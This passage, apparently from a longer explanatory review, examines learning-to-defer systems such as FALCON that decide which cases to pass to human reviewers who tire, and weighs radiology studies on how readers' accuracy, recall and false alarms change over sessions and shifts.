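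The researchers attribute FALCON's lead to how it accounts for fatigue. Their simulation makes this unlikely, because the simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every image. If the example reviewer takes 120 cases, they will get about 104 right, regardless of which cases the system defers or when those cases arrive. The system should therefore defer the 120 cases the model is most likely to get wrong, whatever the fatigue curve. Fatigue should affect how many cases the system defers, but the coverage target already fixes that number.

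The target allows the number of deferred cases to vary between sessions, but controlling this variation would gain little. If a system that ignored fatigue deferred half of the cases on average, the count would typically vary by about seven per session by chance. Holding it constant would raise accuracy with the example reviewer by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with FALCON's 3-point lead on CIFAR-100.

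Most of FALCON's lead probably comes from how the systems were trained. The rival systems learned from simulated reviewers who had labelled every image in the session and were therefore tired for much of it, whereas FALCON learned from reviewers who tired only from the cases it sent them. This difference may also be why FALCON's lead grows with the rate of fatigue. Its easy transfer to new reviewers is also consistent with this explanation, since the best cases to defer are the same for all of them.

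Two further tests would help to settle the question, one that adds rejection learning as a baseline and one that trains FALCON without any workload information. The published ablation instead added a memory to the one-stage method without reinforcement learning, which improved the method's accuracy at high coverage but reduced it at low coverage.

### Difficulty, rest and a second reviewer

Tracking fatigue could matter much more if accuracy depended on the case. Suppose fatigue lowers a reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 60% on hard cases, but only from 98% to 96% on easy ones. The order of the work would then matter, because the system should avoid using up the reviewer's fresh hours on easy cases. Hard cases may also be more tiring, but FALCON counts every case as one unit of workload, which the researchers list among the limitations of their model.

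The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a session. An hour's rest after 100 reviews leaves them just as tired, so scheduling breaks or spreading cases out has no benefit in the simulation.

With only one reviewer, the system can't pass work to someone fresher. If the example reviewer takes 120 cases, their average accuracy is about 86%. Two such reviewers with 60 cases each would average 94%. DeCCaF could produce this split without modelling fatigue by limiting each reviewer to 60 cases, as long as the firm knew roughly when its reviewers begin to tire.

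### How radiologists' accuracy changes over a session

The researchers also tested FALCON with a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose recall (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again beat its rivals, this time on the Chaoyang tissue images. The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which analysed a British self-assessment scheme and found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes.

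Recall leaves out false alarms, though. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) report in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* that the readers in that 1997 study tended to miss more cancers as the session went on but also to raise fewer false alarms. About a third of the cases were malignant, so a 12-point fall in recall lowers overall accuracy by 4 points at most, and a 6-point rise in accuracy on the healthy cases would offset that. FALCON's test treated the whole 12 points as lost accuracy.

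Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues also reanalysed six laboratory studies and found very different patterns. The share of abnormal cases that readers detected fell by 41 percentage points over the course of 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest x-rays, but rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms. The CT images scrolled past at a fixed speed, which may have made that task more tiring. About half of the cases in most of these studies were abnormal, far more than in routine screening, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers.

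*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of everyday work, analysed the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 specialists. As readers went through 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they caught didn't change measurably. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one arm of the trial, two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders, and both showed the same trends, so differences between the women can't explain them.

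These readers chose when to stop, and those who felt tired may have taken a break before their accuracy suffered. A system that keeps sending cases until a quota is full would take away that choice. After a break, the readers recalled more women again, though not as many as at the start of the day. FALCON's curve does not include this partial reset.

In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined 2.9 million readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* and found fewer false alarms but also slightly fewer detected cancers later in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put the change over the first 100 cases at 10 fewer false alarms and 0.2 fewer detected cancers per 1,000 readings. If a false alarm costs more than a fiftieth as much as a missed cancer, that change lowers the total cost of errors. The readers seem to have become less willing to call a case suspicious,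 which reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers. A single accuracy curve can't represent this, so a cost-sensitive system would need one curve for missed cases and another for false alarms.

When accuracy starts to fall also depends on the task. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (2024), readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans in a batch. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* (2023) followed 23 readers through 40 three-dimensional mammograms. Their blinks grew longer, a known sign of fatigue, but their accuracy didn't change. FALCON's researchers plan to add fatigue measurements to their system, and this result suggests that the system could then take cases away from people who are still reading well.

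Fatigue over a whole working day may matter more than fatigue within a session. The review *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) describes an experiment in which 40 readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day's work. Their ROC-AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Another review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025), cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. But in the emergency department studied in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), supervisors corrected reports no more often at night than by day. This may be because the night staff had fewer reports per hour and compulsory rest before and after their shifts.

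### Following a reviewer's recent results

Since fatigue varies so much, a system could track a reviewer's performance instead of assuming a fatigue curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to decide when to defer. With each case, the network also receives the reviewer's latest known result, right or wrong. The system learns a result only after it has deferred a case and someone has checked the reviewer's decision.

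To find realistic patterns, Mou and colleagues looked at 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves, and nine of those had failed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers built simulated reviewers from three of the 18. With these reviewers, their system was more accurate than one that ignored time by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. The gains were similar when they replayed the three workers' real answers (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers.

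Knowing the reviewer's state helps here because accuracy varies with time rather than with the number of cases deferred, so the system can defer more while the reviewer is doing well and less during a lapse. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern in advance, since withholding all the recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the reviewer departed from that pattern. They added as much as 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy.

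For a test on chest x-rays, Mou and colleagues used a study of 117,402 reports to model how radiologists' performance changes over a working week. When scaled to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should defer. They therefore multiplied the changes within each day by six for one group of radiologists and by three for another, and call the result a stress test.

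A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer can't tell when that person has recovered, a problem similar to the one with DeCCaF's assignments. Mou and colleagues, like Alves and colleagues, suggest sending the reviewer occasional cases to check.
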